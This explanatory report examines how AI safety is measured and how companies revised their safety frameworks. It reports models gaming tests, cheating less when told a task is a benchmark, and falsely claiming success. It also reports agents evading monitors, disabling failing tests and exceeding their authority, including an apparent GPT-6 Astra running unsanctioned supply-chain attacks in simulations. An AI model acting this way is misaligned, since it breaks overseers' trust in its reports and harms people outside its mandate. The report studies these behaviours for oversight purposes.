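A model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding work. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, when asked to complete a cybersecurity test, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI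 had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

Estimates of cheating also depend on how closely auditors check for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that one audit of a popular hacking benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis individually checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, which did not forbid cheating, 37.1% of successes involved it. Stricter prompts made cheating much rarer but did not stop it. The audits differed in their methods, their models and what they divided by, so the steep increase across the three figures is not evidence that cheating became more common.

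### What goes wrong with test scores

Tests stop being useful when nearly every model does very well or very badly, a problem researchers call saturation. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, so a successor that cheated half as often would look almost the same. Harder tests can be expensive. One testing company told Axios that a tougher cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

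Developers can also train their models on a test or on very similar tasks, which raises the score more than it improves behavior elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable an obvious chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

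| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the extra line in the prompt, the newer version cheated 40% less often than the older one. Adding that one sentence more than doubled the measured reduction, to 87%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task. In peralice's broader benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, while Gray Swan found the same rate for both.

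A fourth problem is that a safety test may mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared many models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. The two were closely correlated on several benchmarks, including one that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company can improve its results on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, and then present this as progress on safety.

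Later results suggest that resistance to attack and cheating are better measures because they are less closely tied to capability. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort companies put into them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but how often they tried did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

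AISI points out that danger can grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that by December 2026 both models could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. Test results are therefore most useful alongside a measure of what the model could do if it misbehaved.

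### Whether competition makes models behave better

Some observers think that competition has improved safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making the models behave well. Customers are one source of these incentives. A business that lets an agent work on its files loses money if the agent deletes them or falsely reports that it has finished, so it will prefer a supplier whose agents do neither.

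Rinehart's main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models in realistic situations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehavior. During 2025, misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete intensely.

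Competition may reward good behavior, but it has not made every company's models behave well. Rinehart acknowledges that xAI, which competes in the same market, did not share in the improvement. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs.

Customer demand doesn't explain the pattern of safeguards well either. AISI found some of the strongest safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons, yet most businesses gain little from a model that refuses those requests. Fear of a catastrophe, a company's own safety framework or expected regulation seem more likely reasons.

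Customers can also reward only the behavior they notice. They will quickly discover a deleted database, but they may never learn that an agent disabled a failing test. Competition could therefore reduce obvious misbehavior much faster than hidden misbehavior. Zhang's study found severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents falsely claiming success in real coding work, but it covers too short a period to show whether either is becoming rarer.

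The Petri scores may also overstate the improvement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that with such auditors "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Hill-climbing, or repeatedly making changes that raise a score, can produce real progress but also risks training to the test. In simulations that AISI built with Petri in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors, so the 2025 trend did not continue on every measure.

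The evidence supports a limited version of Rinehart's claim. Several leading companies made their models behave better in ordinary work while competing hard. Nobody has shown that competition caused the improvement, which would require a comparison with companies under less competitive pressure. A company's safety standard can also fall while its models' behavior improves, if the company accepts more risk from their new capabilities.

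### When outcomes come too late

Outcome indicators are of little use for rare disasters. If weaker precautions raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through three years without one would fall only from 97% to 94%. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing from three quiet years about whether the risk had doubled, and clear evidence would come only after a catastrophe had happened.

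Near misses are more frequent and can give earlier warning. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. The first case that routine monitoring could not have caught would be an important change, even if the total number of incidents had fallen.

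Near misses are recorded only if someone looks for them, so a careful company may report more of them than a careless one. Companies could reduce this bias by publishing how much activity they searched along with what they found.

For the most severe risks, researchers must therefore rely largely on process indicators. These are useful only if they are related to safety, which researchers seldom check. AISI came close to such a check when it concluded that effort largely determines the strength of safeguards, but it did not publish a measure of each company's effort to compare with the results.

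Existing scores allow a rough check. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, which mostly grades what companies do and disclose, ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, much lower, xAI. Ranking the same four by how rarely their models cheated in Gray Swan's tests, with Gemini 4 Neon representing Google, gives the same order except that OpenAI comes first and Anthropic second. This is encouraging, but two random rankings of four companies would agree at least this well one time in six. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, Google falls below xAI.

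A larger study would also have to account for causation in both directions, as in the comparison of smog and emissions rules in Los Angeles. OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, so a simple comparison over time would show more safety work alongside more known incidents. Researchers could instead compare each company's precautions in one year with its models' behavior in the next, using tests the company did not choose. Even then, they would learn mainly about common failures. Precautions that stop an agent from deleting files may do nothing to stop someone from using a model to build a biological weapon.

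## Telling a lowered standard from a justified change

When a company loosens a safety rule, it may have lowered its standard or discovered that the rule was mistaken. To tell which, researchers need to know what happened to accepted risk, which is the risk that remains after a company's safeguards and that the company is willing to take. OpenAI used a similar idea in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in late 2023, which tracked risks both before and after safeguards. A simple formula is

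Accepted risk = chance that a dangerous flaw gets past the safeguards × harm if it does

In the earlier example of manual and automated testing, the share of flaws missed falls from 22% to 14%. If a missed flaw does one unit of harm in both cases, accepted risk falls from 0.22 to 0.14. But if each missed flaw in the newer model could do three times as much harm, accepted risk rises to about 0.41, nearly twice the original level, even though the tests are better. The company could bring the risk back to 0.22 by running its automated tests for 13 days instead of 10.

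A company can also be justified in changing its standard when new evidence changes how much protection it needs. If it learns that a flaw would do only a third of the harm it had feared, it can miss three times as many such flaws without taking more risk than it originally intended.

Nobody can measure the likelihood or harm of a catastrophe well, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Six tests can help, though each can give the wrong answer.

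### Six tests and how they go wrong

Researchers can apply the old rule to the new model. If the old rule would have blocked a release that the new rule allows, the requirement has become weaker. That may still be the right decision, because the old rule may have been a mistake, for example if a model could fail it without being dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had concluded that the ability did not require those safeguards at the level it first set.

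They can also check whether the company gave its reason before the rule became a burden. A company that finds a flaw in its rule just as the rule is about to delay a product deserves less trust than one that described the flaw a year earlier. But a rule often gets its first real test when a model comes close to a threshold, so an honest company may discover a flaw just when following the rule becomes difficult.

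New evidence should sometimes make requirements stricter. If it were equally likely to justify loosening or tightening a requirement, a company that revised eight requirements would loosen all eight only about 0.4% of the time. Zhu's finding that companies weakened three-quarters of the commitments they changed is therefore a reason for suspicion. But if companies deliberately made their first rules overcautious, most of what they learn would justify loosening them. Companies can also make the record look balanced by adding a few requirements that are easy to meet.

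A company that replaces a safeguard can try to prove that the new one protects at least as well. For example, it could plant the same flaws in a model and count how many the old and new methods each find. The test covers only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant. Proof is also hardest to get for rare catastrophes, so requiring it could keep a bad rule in force for years.

When a company changes a safety standard, researchers should separate the reasons it gives about risk from those about its competitors. If the company says that an ability is less dangerous than it feared, outsiders can ask for the evidence. If it says that its competitors don't take the same precaution, that doesn't show the precaution was unnecessary. This distinction can mislead, because competitors' conduct sometimes affects how much a safeguard helps, and because a company can describe a commercial reason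 in technical language.

Looking at later outcomes is the slowest way to tell whether a change was justified. A run of serious near misses after a company relaxed its monitoring would suggest that it had made a mistake, but the absence of near misses wouldn't show that the change was justified, because the company may have taken a bad risk and been lucky.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In Version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026, Anthropic promises to take some precautions whatever its rivals do, including keeping or improving its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It presents other, more ambitious precautions as recommendations for the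 whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Earlier versions already had exceptions, which widened over time. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced the first two in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

| Version | When Anthropic could proceed without the stronger safeguards |
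|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If Anthropic judges that the benefits justify the risk, unless it has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards |

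Williams and Freund say the latest revision changed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on competitors.

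Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the evidence made only a weak case for government action.

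It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. He also argues that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely.

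Critics reply that a commitment is meant to hold when it becomes inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the early text and many staff statements made the commitments seem much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

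Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to pause.

### How version 3.0 does on the tests

The old and new policies required much the same safeguards for the models that Anthropic had in February 2026. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

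The policies differ more for future models. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 drops that threshold and keeps only the higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such models are safe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so itself. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, so outsiders could usefully ask whether the company's newest models meet the old threshold.

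Anthropic has a fairly good case on timing. The argument about rivals dates back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed such policies in the month that Anthropic published the first one. METR suggested that developers could include an exception for cases where reckless rivals rushed ahead, as long as they openly admitted that their own work was no longer safe. Thomas says staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025. But Anthropic's first policy had only the narrow emergency exception, and by 2026 the company was already under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

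New evidence has sometimes made Anthropic stricter. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it was not sure the model needed them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy adds sabotage by AI systems to the risks it covers and extends risk assessments to some models used only inside the company. But the 2024 revision loosened one requirement by extending the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six.

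Anthropic has not shown that the measures replacing the pause offer as much protection. One is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and that it will proceed anyway. If Anthropic justifies proceeding by comparing itself with rivals, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. These measures could reduce risk by informing the public or keeping staff focused, but they do not stop a dangerous model. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried that danger could now grow slowly without a single moment that sets off an alarm.

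Most of Anthropic's reasons concern rivals, politics and cost. The ambiguous test results are evidence that fixed thresholds are hard to use, but they don't show that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had assumed.

On the public record, Anthropic lowered its written standard for its own future models. It is less certain whether its practice will also change, since many people doubted that it would ever have paused. The tests cannot settle whether the change increases the total risk to the world. Suppose there is a 10% chance that rivals cause a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses. If Anthropic continues instead, it adds a 1% chance of its own, but its research and influence reduce the rivals' chance to 8.5%, so the total falls to about 9.4%. If they reduce the rivals' chance only to 9.5%, the total rises to about 10.4%.

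Nobody knows the real numbers, so a company can easily choose the ones that favor going ahead. Mowshowitz fears that pointing to worse rivals will become a "basically universal excuse". As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's argument would also be more convincing if the company pushed harder for regulation, because binding rules for everyone would solve the problem it describes.

Karnofsky's claim about distorted assessments is easier to check. If the old rule discouraged candor, Anthropic should now be more willing to conclude in its Risk Reports that a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers could compare these reports with the company's earlier system cards.

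### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) no longer covers the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. Under the first version, a model counted as Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company said persuasion did not meet its criteria.

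Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing policies. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but argued that OpenAI still had its own responsibility.

OpenAI's explanation is about how to define a severe risk and is not evidence that persuasion is less dangerous. A model that met the old Critical threshold could influence elections or recruit people for attacks, which seems severe. The requirement that a risk be measurable is also a weak reason to stop tracking it, since a company that cannot measure a danger has no grounds for assuming it is small.

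OpenAI could defend the change by showing that its other policies would hold back a model that met the old threshold. It could also run its old persuasion tests on GPT-6 Astra and publish the results. If Astra scored far below the old threshold, the change would have made little difference so far. Without such evidence, removing persuasion appears to lower the written standard, though its effect on accepted risk is unknown.

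A researcher should apply the tests to each change separately, because it would be unfair to judge the whole revision by this one change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). But he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and OpenAI also announced stronger requirements for what counts as reducing a risk sufficiently.

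### Clauses that depend on rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks compared a model's risk with that of rival models, or seemed to allow this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses were the most explicit. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to tools already available, which may include other companies' models.

Meta considers a model's risk critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this could exempt two equally dangerous models from different companies, because if either were absent, the other could still enable the scenario.

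The basic argument for such clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second company's safeguards may protect very few people. Relaxing them could then be a justified reassessment, since new evidence would show that they no longer did much good.

To make this case, a company has to show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Each of these is difficult to show. Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they may not see safeguards that a rival keeps confidential. They also have a commercial reason to underestimate a rival's precautions.

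Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three: attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 70 know about the rival's unprotected model and can use it. If a more popular company removes its safeguards, all 100 can get help, an increase of 43%. Attackers who use both models could gain still more if one is better at planning and the other at laboratory work.

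The argument is much weaker for accidents. Bad medical advice from one company's model does not make the same advice from another harmless, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. The risk of losing control of AI systems can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and they might also help each other.

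Williams and colleagues warn that such clauses can cause a race to the bottom, because the least careful company can set the level for everyone else. Standards can also erode gradually, through changes that each look small. If six companies each make one change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 34%.

OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, so adding one in 2025 weakened its written rule even if the company never uses it. The clause does make later checks easier, because it requires OpenAI to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. None of the frameworks Williams and colleagues examined explains how the company would make this comparison. A company that relaxes a safeguard for this reason should have to publish its evidence on all three points for each kind of risk. If it does not, researchers should count the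 change as a lowered standard.

### Three disputed releases

A company can also break a rule without changing it. If it does so repeatedly, it lowers the standard in practice. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it can be to establish even a single breach. Gallagher describes all three for The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter oversight, so the account comes from a critic.

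OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

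The best evidence on the wording is an analysis from April 2025, ten months before the dispute began, when its author had no reason to favor either side. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* read the new text as making cybersecurity the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Adler and Mowshowitz also concluded that the text was clear. OpenAI offered its narrower reading only when the broader one had become a problem for the company.

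The release was therefore probably a breach. The tests do not show whether it was dangerous, because a model that cannot work independently for long may need fewer safeguards. But OpenAI could not reliably show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this limitation. If OpenAI now rewrites the framework to match its narrower reading without that evidence, it will also have lowered its standard.

Google's case depends on facts that only Google has. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A score almost three times as high seems to meet that condition.

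A Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this new model, which would mean people had used it for a week before Google announced it.

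The high score alone does not prove this, because more computing time per answer can also raise scores on reasoning tests. If Google ran suitable evaluations before the update, it may have met its commitment to evaluate but failed to disclose the results in time. Google could settle the question by stating which model Deep Think used and when the additional evaluations took place.

xAI's case is the clearest. In August 2025, as described earlier, it released Grok Code Fast 1 although the model exceeded xAI's own 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, and it replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding agent, which can take actions on its own. xAI's reply might justify a separate limit for coding models, but the company gave this reason only after a model had failed. On Gallagher's account of the rule,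 which mentions no exception for coding, the release was a breach.

Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made its models more honest because of the limit, or it may have tuned this one to pass the test. xAI removed the number from its rule in June 2026, so a model as dishonest as Grok Code Fast 1 would no longer automatically break the rule, and the count of breaches could fall even if Grok became less honest. To avoid being misled, researchers can keep comparing each new Grok model with the old 50% limit, if xAI publishes the results or lets outsiders run the test.
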